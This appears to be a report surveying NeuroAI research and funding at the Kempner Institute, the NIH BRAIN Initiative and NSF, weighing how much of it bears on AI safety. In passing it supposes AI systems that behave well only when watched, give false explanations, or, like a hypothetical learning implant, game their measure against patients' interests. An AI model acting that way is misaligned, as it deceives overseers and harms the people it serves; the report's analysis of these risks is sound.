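The institute's most decorated recent paper is about masked diffusion models, not brains. These models learn to fill in blanks in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Training on every order is hard because some orders require the model to guess a blank before it has the information to do so. Kakade and his collaborators showed that the trained model can avoid this difficulty by choosing which blank to fill next. This raised accuracy on logic puzzles such as Sudoku from below 7% to about 90%, better than larger left-to-right models. The paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, which received roughly 12,000 submissions. Jaeyeon Kim, its co-first author, is among the institute's new graduate fellows.

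A follow-up lets such models produce text of any length. The team used 16 of the cluster's H100s for the final training. Accuracy rose from 58% to 67% on mathematics problems and from 52% to 65% on filling gaps in code.

In a NeuroAI study of 224 vision networks, George Alvarez, Talia Konkle and their collaborators measured how well each network's internal activity matched activity in the brain. Two published networks usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one resembles the visual cortex more than the other, so the researchers compared networks that differed in one factor while the others were held constant. The images a network had been trained on had the largest and most consistent effect. Architecture and training task, which neuroscientists had often credited for the resemblance, made very little difference.

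This result suggests that funders of brain-like architectures can't use this kind of brain score to determine which design is better. Another item on the institute's publication list states in its title that brain responses to inanimate objects are "equally aligned" with AlexNet, a network from 2012, and with modern networks. Such findings could mean that very different networks arrive at the same solution as the brain, or that the scores are too crude to tell the networks apart, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* found for standard benchmarks. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it weakens the case for using brain scores to choose between models for any purpose, including safety.

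A team including Cengiz Pehlevan, Venkatesh Murthy and Samuel Gershman investigated whether something similar to "grokking" happens in mice that keep practicing a task they have mastered. Some artificial networks grok: they get every training example right early on, but only much later become good at examples they have never seen. The team reanalyzed published recordings from the sensory cortex of mice whose performance had already leveled off. They found that the activity patterns for different classes of stimulus kept moving apart, and a simple model reproduced the effect.

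The researchers argue that overtraining could strengthen what an animal has learned and help it generalize. The parallel with grokking is suggestive, but a simple model that reproduces a pattern doesn't show that the brain produces it in the same way. The study establishes more firmly that behavior can stay the same while the brain keeps changing. The same is true of language models. In another Kempner study, Saphra's team found that a model can acquire particular skills in sudden jumps during training, which were hidden until the team looked for them, so evaluators who only watch a model's overall score could miss a new ability.

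Two studies used sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and single numbers rarely mean anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Here x is the model's activity, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. Training pushes most of the z values to zero while keeping the sum close to x. If training goes well, each direction corresponds to a concept, such as "dog" or "written in French."

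Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues applied the autoencoder to models that handle both images and text. Common concepts stayed the same across training runs, but rare ones varied. Most concepts responded to only images or only text, but many lay close to a region that the two shared. The team devised a "Bridge Score" to find pairs of linked concepts, which point in similar directions and become active together on matching images and captions.

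Thomas Fel, Demba Ba and colleagues found that each type of sparse autoencoder has built-in assumptions about the shape of a concept and detects only the concepts that fit. Real networks contain concepts of many shapes, so an autoencoder can miss some completely. The team built a new type, called SpaDE, to cover cases that earlier ones miss. For someone hoping to use these tools as a safety check, the limitation matters more than the fix. The instability of rare concepts is also worrying, because a dangerous behavior may well be rare.

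### What the publication list contains

The annual report ends with a list of papers, posters and talks, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The list has 351 entries after merging repeats. The table groups them by subject, based on the title, and uses the venue when the title doesn't make the subject clear.

| Group | Rule | Works | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-related | About brains, human or animal minds and behavior, or brain-like models | 116 | 33% |
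| General machine learning | Everything else, including 50 works that apply AI to medicine and other sciences | 211 | 60% |
| Interpretability | About a model's internal workings or explanations of its output | 19 | 5% |
| Technical AI safety | About making AI behave as intended or preventing its misuse | 5 | 1% |

Of the five safety works, one tests how a chatbot's guardrails change with context, and another examines how language models trade off values. A third found that alignment training makes models less conceptually diverse. The fourth is about collusion by language models, and the fifth is about watermarks for AI systems that design proteins. Judging by the titles, none is about keeping a very capable system under human control.

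A looser rule raises the total only to 11, or 3%, by adding four works on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and two on more efficient alignment methods. Rajan also co-authored two papers on military AI, one of which warns that autonomous weapons could destabilize international politics. Both are about policy, so they stay in the general group, but they show that Kempner researchers can take up dangers their institute doesn't mention.

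Nine titles on the list contain the word "alignment", but only two use it in the AI safety sense. Most of the other papers compare models with brains or with each other, and one is about how the olfactory areas on the two sides of the brain match up.

Some of the sorting is debatable, especially between brain-related work and general machine learning, as with psychologists' studies of language models and physicists' studies of abstract networks. Titles can also mislead. For example, the study of hidden jumps in training counts here as general machine learning, but the institute files it under interpretability. Moving a couple of dozen items would not change the order of the groups.

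A bigger difficulty is that the list covers work by people connected with the institute, and the gift did not fund all of it. The list includes experiments on live mice from Sabatini's own laboratory, and many affiliates have other grants, such as Chung's from the NIH BRAIN Initiative. Some pages of the annual report are headed "Annual Narrative and Financial Report," but its table of contents has no financial section, so readers can't tell how the $33 million a year is divided among the themes.

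### Whether interpretability counts as safety work

The share of the institute's work that concerns safety depends almost entirely on whether its 19 interpretability works are included. Safety makes up 1% of the list without them and 7% with them. The latter figure rises to 10% if one leaves out the brain-related works, few of which would appear at a machine learning conference. In the LessWrong count of conference papers, which included interpretability as a safety topic, safety made up 8.3% in 2026 and less in earlier years. The Kempner Institute's share is therefore about average or somewhat higher if interpretability is included, and far below average if it is not.

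The case for counting interpretability as safety research is that a model's answers are poor evidence of what it is doing. A system that had learned to behave well only under observation would pass every behavioral test, and looking inside might be the only way to catch it. Researchers first have to build tools for this and find out which ones are reliable. For example, without the finding that sparse autoencoders miss whole classes of concepts, a safety team could rely on a faulty tool for years.

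One argument against counting this work as safety research is that understanding a model helps with nearly everything one might want to do with it. Haim Sompolinsky and collaborators developed a theory of how information travels through a language model's attention layers, and they suggest using it to remove parts of the network, leaving a smaller model that is equally capable. Much of the Kempner's interpretability research also has a scientific motive. Fel wants to explain why large vision models generalize so well, and hopes to use the answers to study human intelligence. Konkle's group uses sparse autoencoders to find the concepts inside artificial networks, as part of its work on connecting artificial and biological vision. If research counted as safety research because it could someday help, much of neuroscience would count too.

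Part of the disagreement comes from conflating whether Chan and Zuckerberg meant to fund AI safety with whether their money made AI safer. Funding curiosity-driven interpretability research is not evidence that they meant to fund safety, even with Chan's remark at the launch about how little anyone understands these systems. But the research might well have made AI safer, whatever their motives.

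For the second question, a reasonable test is whether the researchers tried to use their method to predict, detect or correct a failure that matters. A map of the concepts in an image model doesn't pass. Judging by their titles, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* seem closer to passing. Counting both would raise the safety total from five to seven.

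Hadas Orgad, one of the research fellows chosen in 2025, would pass easily. She studies the internal mechanisms of AI models to reduce "failures in safety, fairness, and reliability," and develops ways to intervene when a model produces unsafe or fabricated output. She is the only one of that year's eleven fellows whose published description mentions safety. Because fellows choose their own subjects and leave within three years, this work depends heavily on who the current fellows are. Papadimitriou and Saphra, who led two of the interpretability studies described above, have already moved to other universities.

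## The NIH BRAIN Initiative

Ten NIH institutes and centers jointly run the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies), which began in 2013. Congress funds it in two ways, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Each year, it gives the ten institutes and centers base funding as lines in their own budgets. It also provides funding through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set the amounts in advance for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2026, when this funding ends.

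By 2024 the NIH BRAIN Initiative had paid for atlases of cell types, maps of the brain's wiring and archives of recordings from people and animals. These don't explain how a brain reasons or plans, and the initiative's staff hoped that AI models could help them develop a theory from the data. J. Brad Aimone, who works on brain-like computers at Sandia National Laboratories, made a medical case for this work in the *NIH BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop 2024 Final Program Book* (2024). He wrote that researchers now have data for detailed models of brain processes that they can relate to diseases. They also have a growing set of treatments that could transform mental healthcare, but still lack the data and strategies to fit them to individual patients. The workshop's organizers didn't mention money, but it may have been another reason, since the initiative's budget had just fallen by 40% and modeling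 old recordings costs less than making new ones.

### The workshop of November 2024

The initiative held its NeuroAI workshop on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, on November 12 and 13, 2024. It drew 193 people in person and 1,749 online, from 48 countries, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024). Joseph Monaco and Grace Hwang, both NIH program staff, organized the workshop. Both had previously researched brain-inspired control of robots, and Hwang had led an NSF funding topic on energy-efficient circuits modeled on the brain. Their backgrounds may partly explain why a health agency devoted the workshop's second day to hardware and robots.

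Five outside scientists planned the program with them. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor gave the opening keynote. Doris Tsao studies how primates see, and Blake Richards looks for principles of intelligence common to animals and machines. The other two, Aimone and Gina Adam, work on neuromorphic computing, hardware that copies features of neurons, mainly to save energy. Zador and Richards co-wrote the 2023 NeuroAI white paper, as did at least two of the speakers, Kwabena Boahen and Andreas Tolias.

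The four sponsors were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Kavli Foundation, the Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute at Johns Hopkins and the Wu Tsai Institute at Yale. The program book acknowledges them but doesn't give amounts.

On the first afternoon, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute moderated a panel of nine funders. Three worked for defense agencies (the Air Force and Army research offices and DARPA), two for NSF, and one each for NIH, the Department of Energy, the Simons Foundation, and the OpenGPU Foundation, which sponsors neuromorphic technology. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative, their shared goals included health and safety, cybersecurity, energy efficiency, and machines that keep learning in extreme or unknown conditions. The last goal is of obvious military interest. It is also close to a concern of safety researchers, because a system that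 keeps learning can drift away from the behavior its makers tested.

### What the guiding questions favored

Before the workshop, the panelists and organizers met to write questions for each of the four sessions. The NIH BRAIN Initiative printed 14 of them in the program book. These questions are the best available evidence of the workshop's purpose, though most of the people who wrote them were researchers who might later apply for funding.

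Zador chaired Session 1, which was about data. Its questions were how to turn the initiative's large datasets into "neural foundation models or digital twins", and what it would take to record natural behavior on a scale that no single laboratory can manage. A digital twin is a computer model fitted to recordings from a particular brain. Tolias, a neuroscientist at Stanford, developed a method called the inception loop that uses such models. His team records from neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse looks at images, and trains a network to predict each neuron's response. They then use the network to find the image that should excite a given neuron most, and show that image to the same mouse to test the prediction.

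A model doesn't tire, so researchers can run any number of experiments on it and save the animal for the few that matter. Tolias concludes from this in his abstract that neuroscience should "decisively move away" from testing one hypothesis at a time and commit to collecting huge datasets of brain activity and behavior. The guiding questions are more cautious and are about how to balance the two approaches. The participants seem to have been cautious too, since the summary describes digital twins as a source of hypotheses, not as complete theories. A model can predict a neuron's response very well while computing it differently from the brain.

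This disagreement is partly about money, because a program with a shrinking budget can't easily pay for both kinds of work. Large datasets need large teams and a few big grants, while most individual laboratories test hypotheses.

Session 2, led by Richards and Tsao, was about comparing brains with AI models. Martin Schrimpf of the Swiss university EPFL runs Brain-Score, a public platform that scores models by how well they match brain recordings and behavior. One guiding question was how to design such measures without "overfitting to specific comparison methods". A poster by Hannah Small of Johns Hopkins suggested that the result of a comparison can depend on what people watch in the scanner. Earlier studies with still images had found that vision models match the visual cortex better if their training includes language. When Small used a movie with sound, that advantage disappeared.

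Tsao complained that in most NeuroAI research, neuroscientists take existing AI models and compare them with brain activity. She wanted neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers to design new foundation models together. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT was more positive about existing models. She proposed using language models as a substitute "model organism" for testing hypotheses, because no other animal has language and researchers who study it can't do the invasive experiments that vision researchers do on monkeys.

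Session 3 was about neuromorphic hardware and theory. The NIH BRAIN Initiative had told participants in advance to treat energy efficiency as a key measure of progress, and 13 of the 28 speakers' abstracts mention energy or power use. Boahen, an engineer at Stanford, made the most quantitative argument. When a chip grows, its signals have farther to travel, and in Boahen's account the energy it uses grows with the square of its size:

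E_chip ∝ N², while E_brain ∝ N,

where N is the number of units. Going from 10¹² parameters, which Boahen calls mouse scale, to a human-scale 10¹⁵ would multiply the energy by a million under the first rule and by a thousand under the second. Boahen also says that a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, runs on 25 watts, and would need 3 trillion watts, as much as the whole United States, if it scaled like a chip. Multiplying 25 watts by 86 billion gives about 2 trillion, so the figure seems to be the same scaling rule applied to the brain. It is an extrapolation, and engineers would change the design long before they reached it. Boahen's own proposal is to change the basic unit of computation, so that it responds to sequences of signals and needs fewer of them.

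Session 4 covered robots and medical devices, where a health agency has the clearest reason to care about energy. Giacomo Indiveri of the University of Zurich pointed out that a wearable or implanted device has to run continuously, often on less than a thousandth of a watt. Indiveri's group builds analog circuits that classify epilepsy signals on a few millionths of a watt. Joseph Hays of the Naval Research Laboratory discussed robots that maintain ships or build structures in space, which face the same limits on size, weight and power. William Nourse of Case Western Reserve University wanted to use the wiring of insect nervous systems as a template for robots that choose their own next task.

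The poster prizes for young researchers went to work in both directions of NeuroAI. Aditya Nair of Caltech won first place for using AI to study aggression in mice. Stimulating one part of the hypothalamus makes a mouse attack, but researchers imaging the area had not found neurons that fire specifically for attacks. Nair fitted a machine learning model to the whole population's activity and found a "line attractor", a row of stable states in which the activity can rest. The farther along the line the activity moved, the more aggressive the mouse was. Nair's team then stimulated groups of neurons identified using the model, and the cells accumulated the input along the line, which suggests the line is a real feature of the circuit. Harrison Espino of UC Irvine, one of two runners-up, built a brain-inspired navigation system for a robot. In twelve hours, the system learned how difficult rough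 outdoor terrain was to cross.

### From a workshop to a Highlighted Topic

The workshop led to a formal notice fifteen months later. The agency posted NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), subtitled "Data Knowledgebase Ecosystem and NeuroAI Integration", on February 24, 2026. The notice runs until September 29, 2027.

The notice has two halves. One asks for a data commons that would join the initiative's separate archives, with work on cell types, on wiring maps, and on recordings matched to behavior. These correspond closely to three big projects that the initiative had already said it would protect: its cell atlas network, its connectivity program and its program on brain and behavior. The other half invites NeuroAI research that uses the combined data, in three directions:

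- interpretable computational models that explain biological mechanisms;
- energy-efficient neuromorphic devices that adapt to the individual, for research and health monitoring;
- studies of embodied intelligence, including how neurons interact with other cells and with the environment.

Most of this comes directly from the guiding questions, including the interest in cells other than neurons. Wolfgang Losert, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had given a talk about astrocytes, support cells that may carry their own slow signals. The notice doesn't name robots or digital twins, but a proposal on either could fit. Applicants must also show "bidirectional knowledge exchange", with biology informing computer design and computing advancing neuroscience. This is a significant condition for a health agency to set, and it excludes laboratories that only want to analyze their recordings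 with a neural network.

The notice is a Highlighted Topic, which NIH uses to tell researchers what its institutes would like to see. Unlike a typical funding call, it has no deadline, rules or set-aside money of its own, and NIH states that it is not a funding opportunity. Researchers apply through a general announcement and compete with proposals on unrelated subjects. Five institutes take part, but only the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke says that it "may dedicate funds", depending on how much money is available, how many good applications arrive and what else it wants to pay for.

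The initiative still issues funded calls. *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), published by The Transmitter, a news site for neuroscientists, describes one released on August 31, 2026. It offers about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who study brain circuits, and gave them 38 days to apply. For NeuroAI, the initiative chose something weaker than a funded call, at least in February.

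The results are also hard to follow because applications that answer the Highlighted Topic go through the same general announcement as any others, so there is no separate competition with a list of winners. The notice appeared after the usual February deadline for new applications, so the next chance to apply was in June 2026. On NIH's normal timetable, a project submitted then would start around April 2027. Any earlier awards would have to come from faster routes or from applications that researchers had already written.

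### Less money after 2026

The initiative's budget peaked two years before the workshop's ideas could have appeared in a grant call. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

When Cures Act money rose by $298 million in 2023, the initiative's best-funded year, Congress cut base funding by $238 million. The total still went up, so the cut did no immediate damage. But when Cures Act money fell in 2024, as scheduled, Congress kept base funding at the reduced level.

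For 2026, Congress added $4 million to the base and the Cures Act amount more than doubled, bringing the total to $429 million, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*. The total rose by about a third, almost entirely because of the Cures Act's existing schedule.

The budget may also fund fewer grants than it appears to. NIH now pays for some grants several years in advance out of a single year's budget, which leaves less for new ones. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* reported that this contributed to a 37% drop in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025. The 2026 law stops NIH from expanding the practice but lets it continue at the 2025 level. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, told Congress in April that NIH had committed only about 15% of its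 budget for outside research halfway through the fiscal year. The institute that might fund the NeuroAI topic also lost its director, Walter Koroshetz, in January.

The Cures Act funding has run out. If Congress keeps base funding at $234 million in fiscal 2027, the initiative will have 45% less than in 2026 and about a third of what it had in 2023. In the months before an April 2026 congressional briefing, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million, which would restore the base to its 2022 level, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

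Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee advanced its bill on June 9, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The bill contains no Cures Act money to replace the $195 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. It would add $100 million for NIH as a whole, which the advocacy group ACT for NIH (2026) welcomed. Even if the BRAIN Initiative got all of that money, it would cover only about half of the shortfall. The Senate committee had released its own version by mid-November, as KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) shows. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, and negotiations were continuing, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations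 Bills*.

NeuroAI is in a poor position to compete for the remaining funding. After the 2025 cut, the NIH BRAIN Initiative listed young investigators and its large projects on cells, wiring and behavior as priorities, but not NeuroAI. The 2026 topic suggests that NeuroAI has since become a higher priority, but mostly as a way to use what those projects produce.

### Which kind of safety

The workshop summary gives the workshop's purpose as understanding the brain and developing "safer, more secure, and efficient computing technologies for health." It doesn't define "safer" or "more secure", but "for health" is a good clue to what they mean. The summary later states that getting these technologies to patients will require balancing innovation, safety and accessibility, with advice from clinicians and patients, and a guiding question for Session 4 has nearly the same wording. Safety here means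 the safety of medical devices. "Secure" probably refers to the privacy of brain data, since Indiveri argues in the abstract that an implant should process its signals locally and securely to protect privacy, though cybersecurity also came up on the funders' panel.

The ethical frameworks fall under neuroethics. In the summary, they are meant to limit risks to "human privacy, agency, and identity", which are concerns for people whose brains are being recorded or stimulated. In an earlier announcement, the NIH BRAIN Initiative called for ethical frameworks for brain-like computing as well as for brains, which could have included the behavior of AI systems. But participants were asked in the program book to consider neuroethics particularly for research on human subjects, data from people, and patients.

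No session was about AI alignment, and neither were any of the 14 guiding questions, the speakers' abstracts or the 18 posters. Where the word "alignment" appears, it nearly always means similarity between a model and a brain. Three people came near the subject in passing:

- Patrick Mineault, then at the Amaranth Foundation, wrote that virtual models of the brain could give insights into "flexible, safe, and human-compatible AI systems". Mineault was also the lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, so this was more than a stock phrase, but the rest of the abstract is about digital twins as a tool for neuroscience.
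- Xinhe Zhang of Harvard, a runner-up for the poster prize, hoped that a method for tracking slow changes in brain activity could guide adaptive AI toward "alignment with cognitive processes and ethical standards". The poster doesn't explain how.
- Juliana Londono Alvarez of Brown University, whose small networks can generate the gaits of a four-legged animal, opposed their use in war and wanted humans to keep control of critical decisions.

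In other abstracts, researchers promise AI that is more robust or easier to interpret, which might help with safety, but they present this as a general benefit of brain-like design. One poster had results to support this claim. R. Leslie Famularo of the University of Maryland combined a model of human hearing with deep learning, and found the combination more robust on audio tasks than black-box methods, with settings that a person could interpret. Famularo suggested using it to fit patients' hearing aids. Alignment may have come up in the discussions, but it is not in the official summary.

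Neuroethics, by contrast, had its own subcommittee within the planning committee, with two NIH co-chairs. Karen Rommelfanger, who directs the Institute of Neuroethics and belongs to the BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics working group, gave one of the 28 talks and returned as a discussant in the last session. She argued that researchers should work on ethical problems in advance, citing AI as an example of what happens when people wait for the harm. Six of the posters include a sentence or two about ethics. The organizers probably asked for this, because one of the six includes a statement that the work "does not directly contribute to neuroethics or AI ethics".

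A health agency has good reasons to take this approach, because its researchers put electrodes in people's heads and those people can be harmed today. One could argue that AI alignment is the responsibility of NSF or the AI companies. The working group has continued despite the budget cuts. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) mentions that Caroline Montojo, the president of the Dana Foundation, was still a member in September 2026.

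This defense would be stronger if the initiative only used AI to study brains. It now requires NeuroAI applicants to show that biology is informing the design of computers, so it also helps build AI. The Highlighted Topic doesn't mention neuroethics or the safety of what applicants build. The "interpretable" models it asks for are models of the brain whose workings a biologist can follow. An applicant could propose to study how an AI system forms its goals, but nothing in the notice would favor that proposal.

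Implants that learn would require neuroethicists and AI alignment researchers to work together. Montojo describes a small pilot study in which Nanthia Suthana and colleagues treated people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They found patterns of amygdala activity associated with fear and traumatic memories, and programmed implanted devices to stimulate the brain when those patterns appeared. These devices follow a rule their makers wrote. The workshop's program book describes future neural interfaces that "learn and adapt", and such a device might be trained to reduce the pattern by whatever stimulation works. It could then learn to suppress the signal while the patient stayed just as afraid. A neuroethicist would want to know whether the patient had consented and could switch the device off. Alignment researchers study the fault itself, in which a system pursues the measure it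 was given at the expense of what people wanted. None of the workshop's abstracts on implants mentions this problem.

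## The US National Science Foundation and defense agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) does not have a health mission, so it is freer than NIH to fund NeuroAI research aimed at building better machines. Its main investment is ARNI, the Columbia-led institute. The $20 million award runs from June 2023 to May 2028, according to Columbia University's *AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence*.

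About half of that money seems to come from the military. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, reported that the Pentagon would contribute $10 million. The money comes from its research and engineering office, although Columbia Engineering's *Team Led by Columbia University Wins $20M NSF Grant* (2023) names the intelligence and security office instead.

ARNI gets about $4 million a year, roughly an eighth of the Kempner Institute's income, and shares it among ten research institutions. Besides Columbia, they include Harvard, Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania, Baylor College of Medicine, Tuskegee University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Amazon, DeepMind, Google, IBM and Meta are industry partners. An even split would give each research institution $400,000 a year, enough for a few postdocs and students. The NeuroAI white paper, published a few weeks before ARNI's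 launch, criticized NSF's AI institutes for letting separate groups pursue separate questions, but ARNI's budget is too small to support much else.

Richard Zemel, a computer scientist who co-founded the Vector Institute in Toronto, directs ARNI. Its researchers work on abilities that animals have and AI systems had mostly lacked: learning from little data, reasoning about causes and uncertainty, and learning throughout life. They also build AI tools for neuroscience. Liam Paninski, one of ARNI's leaders, co-wrote *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025), which describes a model trained on recordings from 83 mice doing the same visual task. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the neural activity and sometimes the behavior, so the model learned to predict each from the other. After further training on new mice, it made both kinds of prediction better than other large models.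 The researchers could also use the model's internal activity to identify which brain region a neuron came from, though they had not trained it for that.

Zemel told Columbia Engineering that ARNI's focus on interpretable models would lead to "trustworthy systems that can explain their reasoning to end users", which he considers critical in healthcare and law. Such explanations would help a patient question a diagnosis, but would help less if the system had reasons to give false ones, which is the case that worries alignment researchers. NSF may not have expected ARNI to cover that case, because it created a separate institute for trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, in the same round. NSF's announcement listed ARNI under "Neural and Cognitive Foundations of Artificial Intelligence".

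ARNI also does outreach. In October 2026, the Dana Foundation agreed to fund a pilot course in a New York City high school to extend that work, according to Columbia Engineering's *Dana Foundation to Fund Neuroscience and AI Education Pilot* (2026).

### Chips, brain maps and machines that keep learning

NSF's engineering directorate has its own NeuroAI program, BRAID (Brain-Inspired Dynamics for Engineering Energy-Efficient Circuits and Artificial Intelligence), which made its first awards in 2022. Teams could receive up to $2 million over four years to design circuits and algorithms that save energy by copying how brain activity changes over time. The program was led by Grace Hwang, who later helped organize the 2024 NIH workshop. Because BRAID aims to improve efficiency, most of its work would not count as safety research under the Emerging Technology Observatory's definition.

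MICrONS was the largest project funded by US intelligence. IARPA began it in 2016 and spent about $100 million, hoping to improve machine learning by working out the algorithms of the cortex. Researchers at Baylor recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched video clips. The Allen Institute in Seattle then sliced and imaged the same piece of brain, and a team at Princeton used AI to trace the wiring. The wiring map and the recordings cover the same cells, so the researchers could compare them. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together the cells lie.

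MICrONS was a great success for neuroscience, but it has so far been disappointing as a way to improve AI, since no widely used learning algorithm has come from the map. It may be too early to judge, because the main papers appeared only in 2025 and it took decades to get from Hubel and Wiesel's work to useful image recognition.

DARPA has funded both hardware and research on how machines learn. Its SyNAPSE program, which began in 2008, paid IBM more than $50 million to develop brain-like chips. This led to TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million artificial neurons that ran on about 70 milliwatts. In 2017 DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines, a program of about $65 million for systems that keep learning while in use without losing what they already know. Such systems would be useful to the military because a drone that encounters something new in the field can't go back to the laboratory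 for retraining. DARPA also funded research on dependable AI through programs such as Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy. Assured Autonomy supported work on continuing to guarantee a system's safety as it learns, a problem that lifelong learning makes harder.

### Five groups and three gaps

NSF had therefore been paying for several kinds of NeuroAI when it held its workshop in Arlington, Virginia, on August 27–29, 2025, to discuss what should come next. The participants split into five groups:

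- The group on embodied cognition thought that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They wanted a "praxicon", a dictionary of movements and the sensations that go with them.
- The language group discussed whether AI should keep language and reasoning in separate modules, as the brain seems to. They also worried that people who rely on AI will lose mental skills.
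- The robotics group wanted robots with layers of control, like an animal's reflexes, movements and plans, and common standards so that laboratories can swap parts.
- The group on learning proposed signals like the brain's dopamine that would tell an AI system when to learn and how much.
- The neuromorphic group's main complaint was about memory. Designs for connecting a chip to large, cheap memory are proprietary and expensive, so academic chips can run only small models.

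Zador and colleagues later organized these discussions around three gaps in AI: physical interaction, learning and efficiency.

On physical interaction, they argue that most AI systems learn from text, images and video that other people collected, while animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. A child has lifted many objects before learning the word "heavy", whereas a language model learns the word only from the words that appear around it. They propose designing a robot's body and controller together, and training the robot to predict the results of its own actions.

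The learning gap is that most models stop learning when training ends. A program that reads medical scans gets worse when it is used at a hospital with different scanners, and it can't correct itself. Brains avoid this partly by having two memory systems. The hippocampus stores single events quickly, and the cortex learns slowly from many of them. During sleep, the hippocampus replays events to the cortex, which can learn from them without overwriting older knowledge. Zador and colleagues want AI systems with similar fast and slow memory systems.

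Zador and colleagues compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the 20 watts that a brain uses. At 20 watts, a brain needs about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in that time. Current hardware is inefficient, but the comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because millions of people can use one trained model and, as Zador and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper, a baby starts with what evolution has already built in.

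Zador and colleagues softened their claim about AI's physical limits as they revised the paper. In April 2026, they wrote that AI "cannot interact with the physical world". By October, they had changed "cannot" to "struggles to" and added that robots with learned controllers could walk on natural terrain and race drones at champion level. They still held that no system could make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen.

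Robots in late 2026 are, by this account, good at some kinds of movement and much worse at handling objects. Zador and colleagues write that a robot's handling still breaks down when objects differ modestly from the ones it trained on. If a model trained mainly on text learned to control a robot well in such conditions, that would be some evidence against the view that intelligence has to start with a body.

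### Goals for five, ten and twenty years

The neuromorphic group drew up a wish list for the next five, ten and twenty years, and Zador and colleagues extended it to all three gaps. The table lists some of the goals.

| Horizon | Model brains | Physical interaction | Learning | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | A coarse digital twin of a mouse brain | Robots that pull back from damaging heat or force | Several memory systems that learn at different speeds | Smartphone AI chips reused in robots and prosthetics |
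| 10 years | A twin of a primate brain | Fleets of robots that share what they learn | AI that keeps track of its own uncertainty | Chips that stack sensors, memory and processing |
| 20 years | A working twin of a human brain | Robots that act on their own among people | Systems that grow from compact, genome-like rules | An AI supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt |

The model brains, the boldest part of the plan, are meant to serve as test beds for the other three columns. Researchers have fully mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse has 500 times as many. In January 2026, Fellous and colleagues hoped for a twin based on a fully mapped mouse brain within five years. The later paper calls only for a "coarse-grained" twin, which a team could presumably build without tracing every connection. It acknowledges that a wiring map does not produce behavior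 by itself, since a simulation also needs information about how the neurons respond and what body they control.

Zador and colleagues say that five-year forecasts tend to be too optimistic and longer ones too cautious. Their evidence is that the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative exceeded their long-term goals. Two successes are weak support for this claim, especially because the people who chose them want funding for another such project.

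Ordinary engineering may also meet some of these goals. Fleets of self-driving cars already share experience, for example, and the companies that run them achieved this without a primate connectome. If engineering meets the physical and learning goals first, efficiency will probably be the strongest remaining reason to fund brain-inspired AI.

### Strengths, threats and safety

The participants also listed their field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The strengths included a wealth of new brain data and the number of possible funders, from NSF and NIH to the military and industry. They named alignment, energy, computing and data as unsolved AI problems that neuroscience could help with. The weaknesses included a lack of theory, costly hardware, too few visible successes, and mainstream AI researchers who "do not care about neuroscience".

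Most of the threats concerned the survival of the field. Companies can outbid universities for people and computers, and current methods may become so dominant that they leave no room for alternatives. The participants also listed the misuse of AI, brain-inspired or not, to spread false information and threaten privacy and security, and they wanted ethical and legal safeguards against it.

The robotics group discussed safety most concretely. Its members thought that a certifiably safe robot must also be safe in what it says, and they suggested that control theory, the mathematics used to keep aircraft stable, could steer language models away from toxic text. Carmen Amo Alonso of Stanford, who gave the keynote, works on this idea and wants to use control theory to make AI more predictable. This is probably the workshop's best link to technical AI safety, but it requires someone to specify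 bad outputs in advance, which is feasible for insults and much harder for deception.

On alignment itself, the language group produced one question and a sentence-long answer, based on Barbara Oakley's work on "pathological altruism", or good intentions that do harm. Several participants went further in their personal statements, which Fellous and colleagues printed at the end of their report:

- Anthony Zador, whose 2023 white paper had not discussed how to control AI, suggested learning from social animals. They cooperate and sometimes act selflessly, and people have built on those instincts by domesticating them.
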